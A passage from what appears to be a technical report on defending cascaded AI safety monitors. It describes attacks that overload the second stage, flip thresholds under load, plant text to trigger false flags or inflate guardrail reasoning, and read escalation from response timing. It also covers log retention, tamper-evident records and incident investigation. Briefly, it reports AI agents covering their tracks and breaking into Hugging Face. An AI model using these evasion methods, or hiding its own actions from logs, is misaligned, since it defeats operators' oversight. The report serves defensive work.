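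Hong and colleagues also split a network between a small device and a cloud server, an arrangement close to a cascade. The device normally sent the server 5% of the pictures from an easy dataset and 67% from a harder one. Under attack it sent 96% and 99.97%, and the average delay rose from 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds to about 11 for both. The added delay was roughly two to five times the 2 milliseconds or so that the attackers needed to alter a picture. A single alteration reused on every picture was much weaker, reducing efficacy by only 3 to 21%.

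Training on altered pictures helped only partly. It raised efficacy under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, but accuracy on normal pictures fell from 89% to about 72%, and most of the retrained networks also used their early exits less on them.

In one version of their attack on language-model cascades, Sun and colleagues tried to escalate every input. When the attacker had full knowledge of a two-stage cascade, the attack raised token cost by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%, but on three of the datasets token cost rose by 38% to 67%.

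Escalation also gives the stronger model a chance to correct mistakes. On the news headlines, accuracy fell to 63% when the attack escalated everything and to 23% when it let wrong answers exit early. An intermediate setting cut accuracy to 50% and raised cost by 37%, so attackers can lower accuracy and raise cost at the same time. The most effective filter for odd-looking text removed just over half of the added cost.

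A low escalation rate saves compute, but it also leaves a cascade more exposed than these percentages suggest. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *GateDrain* that attackers can at most make all their requests escalate. If the normal escalation rate is q, this multiplies their use of the second stage by at most 1/q. The limit was about 2.2 in the cascade that Gu and colleagues studied, where q was 46%, but it is about 18 at the 5.5% rate that Anthropic measured.

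They may not have to alter their inputs. In the same study, a random sample of eight ordinary pictures had a 99% chance of including at least one that escalated. When the first stage tests for topic, as OpenAI's does, harmless questions on that topic escalate by design, and filters for strange text will not stop them.

Attackers can also make each second-stage run use more compute if the second stage reasons in writing. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked language-model guardrails that examine each action of an AI agent before allowing it. Text planted in material the agent reads made the guardrails write 13 to 63 times as much reasoning. Six earlier slowdown methods produced at most 1.2 times as much. In a system of several agents, a verdict took up to 148 times as long, and other agents that shared the guardrail had to wait.

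Limiting the length of the monitor's reasoning caps the compute it uses but can leave it without a verdict. Zhou and colleagues note that allowing the action in that case lets unsafe actions through, while blocking it denies service to legitimate users. A second stage that outputs a score without writing any reasoning, like the classifier in Anthropic's cascade, avoids most of this problem because the compute it uses depends mainly on how much text it reads.

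### Filling the second stage

Suppose the second stage in the invented day of traffic can check 60,000 exchanges a day and normally receives 55,000. An attacker adds 10,000 harmless requests, all of which escalate. They amount to only 1% of traffic, but the second stage now receives 65,000 exchanges and 5,000 go unchecked. The attacker would have needed about 91,000 ordinary requests just to use up the spare capacity.

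If the unchecked exchanges are random, they will include about seven of the 90 harmful ones that escalate, and recall will fall from 81% to 75%. With a larger flood of 65,000 added requests, the second stage could check only half of what it received, and recall would fall to about 40%.

A single hour can be much worse than the daily average. If all 10,000 requests arrived within one hour, they would join about 2,300 normal escalations, but the second stage could check only 2,500. About 80% of that hour's escalations would go unchecked, and the attacker would know when to send a harmful request.

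Delays rise before capacity runs out. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a check, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. At the normal load of 55,000 and a capacity of 60,000, ρ is 55/60 and the average wait is as long as 11 checks. Another 4,000 escalations raise ρ to 59/60 and the wait to 59 checks, although the second stage can still check everything. Using many machines shortens the wait, but it still rises steeply near capacity.

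Gu and colleagues simulated such a queue for a cascade of image classifiers, using running times measured on real hardware. Fifty users each sent an average of one picture a second, and half of them were attackers. When the attackers altered their pictures, the share of their pictures that escalated rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. Nobody sent more requests, but the load on the second stage rose from 63% to 100% of its capacity. For harmless users, the 99th-percentile delay of escalated requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.46. Under other arrival patterns, the factor was between 2.26 and 12.8.

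That simulation needed half of the traffic to be hostile. Gu and colleagues give a formula for the hostile share at which the second stage reaches capacity:

φ* = (C − q) / (a − q),

where C is the second stage's capacity as a share of all traffic, q is the normal escalation rate and a is the attackers' escalation rate. In their cascade, C was 73% and q was 46%, so φ* was 50%. In the invented traffic, C is 6%, q is 5.5% and a is 100%, so φ* is 0.5/94.5, or about 0.5%.

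### Who pays for an overload

An operator has to decide in advance what happens to the 5,000 exchanges that the second stage cannot check.

| Response | Effect in the example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let them through | About seven more harmful exchanges pass, and recall falls to 75% | People whom the harmful answers hurt |
| Hold them | The queue grows by 5,000 a day, which adds two hours to the wait each day | Everyone whose exchange escalates |
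| Block them | About 4,200 of the 5,000 refusals fall on ordinary users | Harmless users |
| Lower the escalation rate | About 5,000 ordinary exchanges that would have escalated get a clean exit | People whom the harmful answers hurt |
| Limit each account | The flood shrinks if it comes from few accounts | Legitimate users whose work often escalates |

No response in the table eliminates the harm from these attacks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of slowdown attacks, describes a chain of models with limited buffers and confidence thresholds. When the chain was attacked, its operators could either let throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discard 96.7% of the data.

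An offline monitor can hold exchanges and catch up overnight if it has spare capacity. A live monitor cannot make a user wait two hours, so holding an exchange soon amounts to blocking it. Attackers can use blocking to deny service to others. In the example, 10,000 harmless requests would cause 4,200 wrongful refusals, more than eight times the total that Anthropic's system flagged per million exchanges.

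If the system automatically raises its escalation threshold during a flood to keep the second stage just full, an attack that wastes compute becomes an evasion attack, because the attacker can choose when the monitor becomes less sensitive. Suppose the threshold is normally 0.10 and rises to 0.12 during the flood. A harmful request that scores 0.11 escalates on a normal day but gets a clean exit during the flood. If the system had instead let exchanges through at random, the request would have had only an 8% chance of going unchecked. The attacker's own harmless requests stay in the queue as long as they score above 0.12, so all the extra clean exits come from other traffic.

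Rules that escalate a fixed share of each batch, such as those McKenzie and colleagues and Pona and colleagues tested, have the same weakness. If a rule escalates 26 of every 128 items, 26 harmless items that rank above a harmful one will keep it out of the second stage. The adaptive thresholds Kiyani and colleagues proposed do not respond to load, so a flood of harmless requests would not move them. A flood of obviously harmful requests could, because each one the second stage confirms as harmful slightly raises the threshold for clean exits. A safer design keeps the threshold fixed under load and requires a person to approve any change.

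Limiting escalations per account doesn't require recognising an attack. If ten accounts send 1,000 escalating requests each and the limit is 100 per account, only 1,000 of the 10,000 requests reach the second stage. But biologists and security researchers may exceed the limit with legitimate work, and an attacker with 10,000 accounts can spread requests so that no account reaches it.

Gu and colleagues tested several policies in their simulated queue. The attackers produced 25 escalations a second, first from 25 accounts and then from 250. The table gives the delay, in milliseconds, that one in 100 escalated requests exceeded. "Verified" users are harmless users who have logged in. The last two columns are for the attack from 250 accounts, and the last of these gives the share of unverified harmless users' escalations that the system rejected.

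| Policy | Verified users, 25 attacking accounts | Verified users, 250 attacking accounts | All harmless users | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,736 | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Limit per account | 252 | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Priority for verified users | 77 | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Limits, reserved capacity and priority | 75 | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| The same, with a cap on all unverified users | 72 | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

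Per-account limits failed once the attackers had enough accounts. Giving verified users priority protected them but tripled the delay for harmless users as a group. The overall cap made the queue fast again by rejecting more than half of the legitimate escalations from unverified users, but 59% of the second stage's work still went to processing attackers' inputs.

In Gu and colleagues' system, a rejected picture keeps the small classifier's label, which they estimate would reduce accuracy for harmless users from 89.7% to 85.5%. But a monitor that falls back on its first stage has only the result that triggered the escalation, so if it lets the exchange through, it clears one it had flagged as suspicious. Attackers are also likely to send harmful requests from unverified accounts.

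A reasonable policy for a live monitor is to give unverified accounts a fixed share of the second stage's capacity, and to hold or refuse any exchanges beyond that share. If exchanges from established accounts also exceed capacity, the operator can let a random selection through and check them when the load falls. This policy mostly burdens new legitimate users. It also fails against stolen accounts, so established accounts need limits too.

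### Getting someone else's work blocked

Attackers can also aim to cause false alarms. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, planted short texts in the prompt templates that software adds to a user's requests. A text of about 30 characters, with no obviously harmful meaning, made the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of the user's requests. To achieve this result, attackers had to know the classifier's internal parameters and have a way to change the template, such as a software flaw or a phishing message. Inserting the text is easier when the target is an agent that reads web pages and shared files, because attackers can leave the text where the agent will find it.

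The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a similar attack on robots. Phrases of one to five tokens, which sounded like plausible safety warnings, made the robots halt in up to 98.3% of cases.

Llama Guard 3 was the only monitor in these tests, so its flags were final, as they would be at an alarm exit. In a cascade without alarm exits, planted text that triggers a false flag only at the first stage causes an escalation, and the second stage can still clear the request. The protection this gives depends on how the cascade combines the scores from its stages.

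In the earlier pesticide example, Anthropic's combined score was −0.25 and the student received the answer. If planted text raised the probe's logit from 2 to 3 and left the classifier's at −3, the combined score would be 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−3) = +0.30, and the system would refuse. Using only the second stage's score would prevent this refusal, but it would also miss the extra attacks that the combined score catches.

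Automatic penalties make the attack more harmful. If an operator suspends accounts after a set number of flags, planted text can get a customer suspended. A limit on escalations per account has a similar weakness, because planted text can use up the customer's allowance.

Before penalising an account, the operator can run the second stage again without the text from templates, web pages or files. This takes little compute because flags are rare. If the flag disappears, the outside text probably caused it. The monitor may still need to block the exchange, since the text could be a real attempt to hijack the agent, but the operator should not penalise the account.

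### What response times reveal

Attackers who want to trigger or avoid escalation benefit from knowing when it happens. If the cascade pauses a response while the second stage runs, they can detect escalation from the delay. Sun and colleagues measured running times with two peaks, one for each stage at which the cascade could stop. In the cascade that Gu and colleagues studied, the first stage took 1.30 milliseconds and the second took 27.4. They did not test whether an attacker could see this difference over a real network, where delays vary. Repeating a request and averaging the times removes much of that variation.

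Gu and colleagues tested attackers who saw only whether a picture had escalated and could try at most 30 altered versions of it. These attackers raised the escalation rate from 46.3% to 88.5%. People who want their requests cleared early could use the same information to find versions that do not escalate.

Other shortcuts in AI services also leak information through response times. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that these times can reveal when a service has reused stored work, and finds vulnerable commercial services. *Time Will Tell* (2024) examines leaks from the length of a model's output, which also affects response time. Asking the model for a 60-word explanation reduced the attack's success rate by 26%, to 61.9%, on GPT-4o but slightly increased it on a smaller model. A monitor's second stage could leak in the same way if it writes an explanation before its verdict,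 and an instruction about length would be an unreliable fix.

The simplest remedy is to delay every response by the time a second-stage check takes, say 0.8 seconds. This uses almost no compute, but in the invented traffic it would delay the 945,000 exchanges that exit early by a total of 210 hours a day, although they never receive a second-stage check. The escalated exchanges wait about 12 hours a day in total. The fixed delay also has to cover the slowest checks. If a flood lengthens the queue beyond 0.8 seconds, escalated responses become recognisable again.

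*Mirage* (2026) proposes a more selective delay for services that reuse stored work. The service still uses the stored result but holds the answer back until a freshly computed one would have been ready. The proposal relies on attackers having to send many related requests to learn anything valuable, which ordinary users do not do. A monitor could similarly delay early exits only for accounts that send many variations of one request.

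Another option is to let the response continue while the second stage runs and stop it only if the verdict is "harmful". An escalated exchange that the second stage clears then looks the same to the user as an early exit, with no delay. But the user also receives 0.8 seconds' worth of a harmful answer, or all of it if the queue is long. That may be acceptable when harm requires a long set of instructions, but not when an agent can do the damage with one command.

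### Load tests and signs of abuse

A load test can measure both how much extra compute escalated requests use and whether they crowd out harmful requests. The operator replays a normal day of traffic on a copy of the system and adds harmless requests that escalate, at 0.5%, 1% and 5% of traffic. The operator also plants harmful requests, then counts how many the second stage checks and measures how long each check takes to start. The test should cover steady floods and short bursts, from a few accounts and from many. It should also include requests that take the second stage unusually long to check, because these can overflow the queue even if the number of escalations doesn't rise.

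To test for false flags, the operator adds outside text to legitimate requests and compares the share that the system blocks with and without that text. Recording the first stage's score separately shows how much an alarm exit would have worsened the result.

In live traffic, a flood is easier to notice than evasion, which barely changes the escalation rate. The flood of 10,000 requests raises the rate from 5.5% to 6.4%. News events and new products can cause similar rises, so the operator also needs the escalation rate of each account. Hong and colleagues suggested flagging users whose inputs pass the early exits unusually often. A security researcher's requests may be escalated often every week, so a sudden change from an account's own history is more informative than a high rate. If the attacker uses each account only once, there is no history to compare, so the operator has to look for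 groups of new accounts or similar requests.

For a single account, the share of escalations that the second stage clears helps distinguish the kinds of abuse. An account with many escalations, all cleared, may be part of a flood. If the second stage suddenly starts to flag an established customer's requests, the customer may have turned to misuse, or someone may have planted text in their work. The share is much less useful across all traffic. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the second stage already cleared more than 99% of escalations, so thousands more harmless ones would barely change the share.

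Queue age, the time the oldest unchecked exchange has been waiting, gives an early warning because delays rise before capacity runs out. But it stops rising once the system starts to turn exchanges away, so it can be misleading. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, the delay levelled off at about 1,757 milliseconds when attackers made up 60% or more of the traffic, and the system rejected the excess. Operators who monitor queue age therefore also need a count of the exchanges that left the queue without being checked.

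## Keeping records that an investigation can use

Suppose one of the ten exit misses in the invented day of traffic is discovered three weeks later, when the police find the model's answer on a suspect's computer. The operator looks up the exchange and finds no second-stage verdict. What the operator stored determines whether anyone can still work out what went wrong.

### Three kinds of missing evidence

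The least serious case is an unrun analysis, where the second stage never examined the exchange but the operator still has the text. The operator can get the verdict that the early exit skipped through a replay, which means running a later stage or a newer monitor on the stored material.

Even a much better monitor cannot examine text that the operator deleted or never stored.

When state is lost, the operator still has the text but lacks something else that investigators need and nobody can recreate, such as the activations of a retired model, the output of a tool, or the earlier version of a web page that has changed since an agent read it.

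Early exit saves compute by skipping later analysis, and does not itself delete any data. A second stage that reads text can examine an exchange three weeks later as well as it could have on the day, if the operator has kept the same version of that stage.

Investigators replaying the second stage also need the first stage's score, because Anthropic's cascade bases its decision on a weighted average of the two stages' logits. Suppose its probe gave the suspect's exchange a logit of −4, and a replay of the second stage now gives +3. The second stage alone would have flagged the exchange, but the combined score would have been 0.55 × (−4) + 0.45 × 3 = −0.85. That is below the cut-off of 0, so the cascade would have let the answer through even if it had escalated the exchange. Investigators who had only the second stage's score would wrongly conclude that the early exit was why the exchange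 wasn't flagged.

If nobody recorded the probe's score, the operator may be able to recompute it by running the stored text through the monitored model again. This also requires the system prompt and the model's weights, so the operator can't recover the activations once the weights are gone. The model generated the text partly at random, but this doesn't affect the rerun because the text is now fixed. Different hardware may round the activations slightly differently, which could change the verdict on a score close to the threshold.

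Keeping the weights of retired models is usually better than storing activations in advance, which takes a lot of space. If a model has 8,192 activations per token in each layer, at two bytes each, a single layer's activations for a 2,000-token exchange take up about 33 megabytes, while the text takes up about 8 kilobytes. For a probe that uses only the average over all tokens, the operator can store that average in 16 kilobytes, but a probe that uses short windows of text would need the full set.

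### What agents leave behind

Agents lose state faster than chatbots because much of what they respond to is outside the conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need to find the cause of an incident. Causes can lie in the system's design and training, in its context (the task, the tools and the information it receives), and in errors the agent makes while working, such as overlooking an input.

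To tell these causes apart, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including classifiers and guardrails. They also recommend recording each tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An activity log may omit some of this. A log of browser snapshots, for example, may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

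Ezell and colleagues give EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of an incident with too little evidence. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot's language model reveal private information. They could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Each failure would require a different fix, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to tell which had occurred.

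Replaying a monitor is much easier than rerunning an agent. The monitor needs only the material it would have read, but this must include the text of web pages as the agent received them, not just links, because whoever planted an instruction on a page can remove it afterwards. Rerunning the agent also requires the exact model version, its settings and random seed, and the same runtime environment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts or environments and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

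### When the verdict decides what to delete

An operator that stores text only when the monitor flags it keeps no record of the exchanges that exit the cascade early as clean. In the invented day of traffic, this operator would keep the 81 harmful exchanges that the cascade caught and delete the 19 that it missed, including all ten missed because of an early exit. Running a better monitor on this archive later could not find any of the missed exchanges.

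Anthropic's terms are a milder version of this rule. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' API inputs and outputs for at most 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?* If a classifier flags a chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The text of a flagged chat can therefore remain available about 24 times as long as the text of a violation the classifier missed.

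Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same two-year and seven-year limits for consumers. Otherwise, chats stay in a consumer's history until the consumer deletes them, and Anthropic then removes them from its storage within 30 days. A consumer who misuses the model in a chat that the monitor clears early can therefore trigger the deletion of that chat.

A limit of "within 30 days" allows text to be deleted sooner, so investigators can rely only on a minimum retention period. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Anthropic has set a minimum period for those models.

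Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts to and outputs from its Covered Models for at least 30 days, whether or not its classifiers flag them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Each failed variation may look unremarkable by itself, so a rule that kept only flagged requests would delete most of the evidence of the attack.

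Automated systems also review the retained text before it is deleted. They can catch something missed because the cascade stopped early, but only if they can recognise what the first stage overlooked.

### The record for every clean exit

Even after the text is gone, a good record shows which analysis took place. The following one describes an invented clean exit.

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
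|---|---|---|
| Exchange, session and account | E-4821, S-90, A-77 | Finding earlier attempts and the rest of a long task |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | Putting events in order |
| Monitored model | Version 4.2, system prompt 31 | Recomputing activations |
| Monitor | Probe 9, second stage 5, settings 17 | Replaying the same versions |
| First-stage result | Logit −3.48, score 0.03, peak at token 412 | Combining it with a replayed second-stage score |
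| Threshold | 0.10 | Seeing how close the exchange came to escalation |
| Stopping stage | Stage 1 of 2, at the end of the text | Separating a complete check from an interrupted one |
| Stages not run | Stage 2, because the score was below the threshold | Identifying what to replay |
| Audit | Selection probability 0.00102, not selected | Weighting audit results |
| Content | Storage address, hash, deletion on 11 November 2026 | Finding the text in time and checking that it is unaltered |

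Records identify accounts and sessions by pseudonyms, which the operator can link to real users through a separate, restricted list. Session identifiers matter most for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents if one continues another's work, so a record should also identify any earlier session that the current one continues.

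The operator has to store the threshold and the selection probability when the exchange exits, because neither is easy to reconstruct months later. The operator may change the threshold the next day, and the selection probability depends on how many exchanges fell into the same group.

The log needs an entry for each stage that did not run, with the reason. A simpler log that recorded only whether each exchange passed the safety check would have identical entries for the three exchanges in the next table.

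| | Exchange A | Exchange B | Exchange C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the simple log | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| First-stage score, with a threshold of 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Second stage | Not run: score below threshold | Ran and cleared it with a score of 0.02 | Not run: queue full |

If all three exchanges turn out to be harmful, each got through for a different reason. A is an exit miss, and B is an error by the second stage. The first stage correctly escalated C, but the operator had too little capacity and let it through. An investigator with the simple log might conclude that the strong classifier had failed three times, when it had examined only B.

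Recording a blank or a zero instead of "not run" causes similar mistakes. At Anthropic's published rates, the second stage would run on only 55,000 of a million exchanges. If the software stored a second-stage score of 0 for the rest, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the second stage had cleared 99.95% of the million.

### The same gap in firewall logs

Web application firewalls stop early in a similar way. They check each request to a website against a list of rules, in order. When a terminating rule matches, the firewall allows or blocks the request and skips the remaining rules.

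Amazon Web Services' *Log examples for web ACL traffic* includes the log entry for a request blocked by a terminating rule. The rule had detected signs of SQL injection, an attempt to insert database commands into a request to a website. The entry identifies the rule and the text that triggered it, and its list of other matching rules is empty. Rules further down the list might also have matched, but the firewall never evaluated them. To find out which rules it skipped, an investigator needs the rule list in the order that applied at the time.

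AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic* lists "allow" as another terminating action, which corresponds to a clean exit. Suppose a company's first rule allows every request from its own offices. If an attacker takes over an office computer, the firewall will allow the attacker's requests without checking them against any later rule. The log will record them as allowed, just like requests that the firewall allowed after checking them against the whole list.

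Empty fields in these logs can have other causes. AWS fills in certain match details only for rules against SQL injection and one other type of attack. For other rules, the field stays empty even when the rule matches, so a reader who doesn't know this could mistake a match for a non-match.

Firewall operators can close part of the gap by setting a rule to count. AWS's *How are the metrics and logs formatted for the count rule action* explains that when a request matches a counting rule, the firewall logs the match and goes on to the next rule. A counting rule placed above the terminating rule therefore shows which requests it would have caught, without affecting any of them. An audit sample provides similar records for a cascade, but only for some clean exits, because running a second stage takes far more compute than checking a firewall rule.

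### What to keep and for how long

The table compares four retention policies for the invented traffic, with 8 kilobytes of text per exchange and 500 bytes for a record without text. It uses Anthropic's rate of 500 flagged exchanges per million. The last two columns show how many of one day's ten exit misses still have their text 20 and 60 days later.

| Policy | Data in storage | After 20 days | After 60 days |
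|---|---|---|---|
| All text for 30 days | 240 GB | 10 | 0 |
| Only flagged text, for two years | 3 GB | 0 | 0 |
| A random 1% of clean exits for two years | 55 GB | 0.1 on average | 0.1 on average |
| Hashes and scores for two years | 345 GB | 0 | 0 |

Of these policies, only keeping every record for a short time is likely to preserve the record of a particular exit miss. How long the records need to be kept depends on how quickly incidents are discovered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Misuse by an outsider may take much longer to discover, since the operator may learn of it only from a victim or the police.

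A random sample is nearly useless for investigating a known incident, because there is a 99% chance that it doesn't include the exchange. But it can show how the traffic and the monitor's mistakes change over time. The operator can run a newer monitor on last year's sample to find a kind of harm that nobody recognised then, and estimate how common it was. Over two years, the sample would collect about 73 exit misses.

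Sampling individual exchanges breaks up patterns. If an attacker sends 300 variations of a prompt, a 1% sample will contain about three of them. Sampling 1% of accounts instead, and keeping all their exchanges, would preserve the whole series if the attacker's account were selected, but it would give a less precise estimate of the overall rate.

Hashes and scores preserve no text. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing one character produces a different hash. If the police recover an exact copy of the exchange from the suspect's computer, the operator can compare its hash with the stored one. A match shows that the copy is genuine, and the operator can then run the second stage on it. The comparison fails if the suspect altered the conversation or kept only part of it. Hashes also protect short texts poorly, since someone with access to the records can hash likely prompts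 and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Storage costs too little to be a reason for discarding chat records, since the text of 30 million exchanges would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Agents produce more text. If each session ran to 900,000 tokens, the average length of the long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests, a million sessions a day would take up about 108 terabytes over 30 days, not counting screenshots.

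The better argument for deletion is privacy. In the hypothetical traffic, 99.99% of the stored exchanges are harmless, and some contain medical problems, unpublished research or company secrets. Hackers may steal these records, courts may demand them and curious employees may read them. Each extra month of retention exposes more innocent people to these risks and preserves only a few hundred more exit misses.

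Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when someone needs to investigate further. They also suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions, have access to shopping accounts or view weapon-related content. The operator can tell from an agent's configuration whether it can make purchases, so extending the period for those agents does not depend on the monitor. Recognising weapon-related content requires a classifier, and if that classifier is also the first stage of the cascade, any text it misses will again be deleted early.

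A reasonable default is to keep all text for at least 30 days, and after that only the flagged exchanges, a random sample and the exit records without text. When the operator learns of an incident, it should immediately suspend deletion for the account involved and for similar exchanges from other accounts. If the incident spans a month of traffic, each day of delay loses another day of evidence.

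### Customers who forbid retention

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after returning the response. Even then, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. A clean exit under such a contract therefore leaves investigators with only a classifier result.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases and suggest restricting who can get these contracts. A short retention period is a possible compromise. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites a no-logging option at Google that still kept logs for 72 hours. That period would give an offline monitor time to run but would have been too short for the Hugging Face break-in.

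Anthropic normally does not offer zero retention for Covered Models. It has made a temporary exception that lets eligible organisations use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 without retention in their own internal applications. Anthropic intends this as a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Under that system, customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, while automated safety monitoring continues.

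Storing the text with the customer solves the confidentiality problem for a hospital or a bank, but it leaves the evidence with the organisation whose employee may have caused the incident. The provider could keep a hash of each exchange, which would reveal any later change to the text. A hash would not prevent the customer from deleting the text, so the contract would also need to require a minimum retention period.

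For customers who still have zero retention, an early exit is final, so the cascade needs to do more work while the text is in memory. The operator should select the audit sample immediately and run the second stage on it before returning the response. A lower threshold for clean exits also makes sense for these customers, because no offline monitor will recheck a missed exchange.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

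The European Union's AI Act will require logs from AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk and support monitoring while it is in use. For most systems, the article does not specify which events to record, so it does not explicitly require a cascade to log the stages it skipped.

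The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The minimum record includes the input data for searches that led to a match. It does not have to include the input for a search that wrongly found no match, so a provider could comply while keeping only the material its system had flagged.

Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and data protection law can override the minimum. The logs may contain only scores and the storage address of the text, rather than the text itself. If the operator deletes the stored text after 30 days, investigators will have six months of scores but only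 the last month of text.

None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

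Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement for Annex III* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the first log retention duties. But the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whom the reporting duty binds in the meantime.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Automatic deletion can remove the relevant text before the report is due. For example, if the police contact an operator 21 days after an exchange and the operator keeps text for 30 days, a report sent 15 days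 after that contact would come six days after the text was deleted.

The article also requires providers to investigate after an incident. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the first stage on the exchange it missed could be such an alteration. An operator that needs to fix the monitor quickly should therefore inform the authorities first and save the old version with its thresholds.

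The Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, which power most chatbots, but it covers only models with systemic risk. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the accompanying Code of Practice, which asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a provider that had deleted most of its evidence could comply with a very thin report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

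The 2026 regulation also allows the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the Act, to order operators under its supervision to retain any data it needs to assess their compliance. Operators that disobey face fines. However, an order cannot recover data that an operator has already deleted.

### Protecting the records

A store of everyone's conversations needs strict limits on access. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations the company retains for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged the content. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot change or suppress. Eligible customers can also add encryption keys that they manage themselves, which gives them more control but may make an investigation depend on their cooperation.

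Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the exit records. An employee might change them to hide a mistake, such as setting a threshold too high. Agents may also have access to the computers that hold the logs, and METR's review of 44 incidents at AI companies found some in which agents tried to cover their tracks. The monitored system should therefore have no permission to change or delete its own logs.

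A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each record from the record's contents and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the operator should send the latest one to an outside party every day. One short string then fixes the contents of the entire log up to that point, without revealing any of them.

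The text should stay outside the chain. If each record contains only the hash of the text, the operator can delete the text after 30 days and the chain will remain intact. Each deletion should have its own record, with the date and the rule that caused it, so that investigators can tell routine deletion from an attempt to destroy evidence.

A hash chain cannot show that a record is missing if the software never wrote it. To detect such gaps, the operator can compare the total number of exit records and escalations with the number of exchanges the model served. If the model served 1,000,000 exchanges and the monitor recorded 999,200, the other 800 either left no record or never went through the monitor.

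## Investigating an incident the monitor cleared

When somebody discovers a harmful exchange that a cascade cleared, the operator has to find out why it got through and whether others did too. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze deletion, and copy the relevant records to a system that the suspected user or agent cannot reach.
2. Define the population, meaning every exchange or agent run in which the same thing could have happened, whatever the monitor's verdict.
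3. Search the population, with a filter that uses little compute if it is too large to review in full.
4. Replay stronger monitors on the known incident and on whatever the filter selects.
5. Reconstruct what the user or agent did, in what order, and which stage let it through.
6. Estimate what the search could have missed.
7. Correct the exit rule, and test the correction on cases that played no part in designing it.

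Two investigations from 2026 show what stored transcripts make possible, where a staged search falls short, and how hard some of these steps are. Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for tests in which its Claude models had reached real computer systems, and outside researchers examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Neither case involved the failure of a deployed cascade. Anthropic ran its tests without the cyber safeguards that protect its released models, as is standard when measuring what a model can do, and OpenAI had also turned off cyber classifiers for its tests.

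### Deciding what to search

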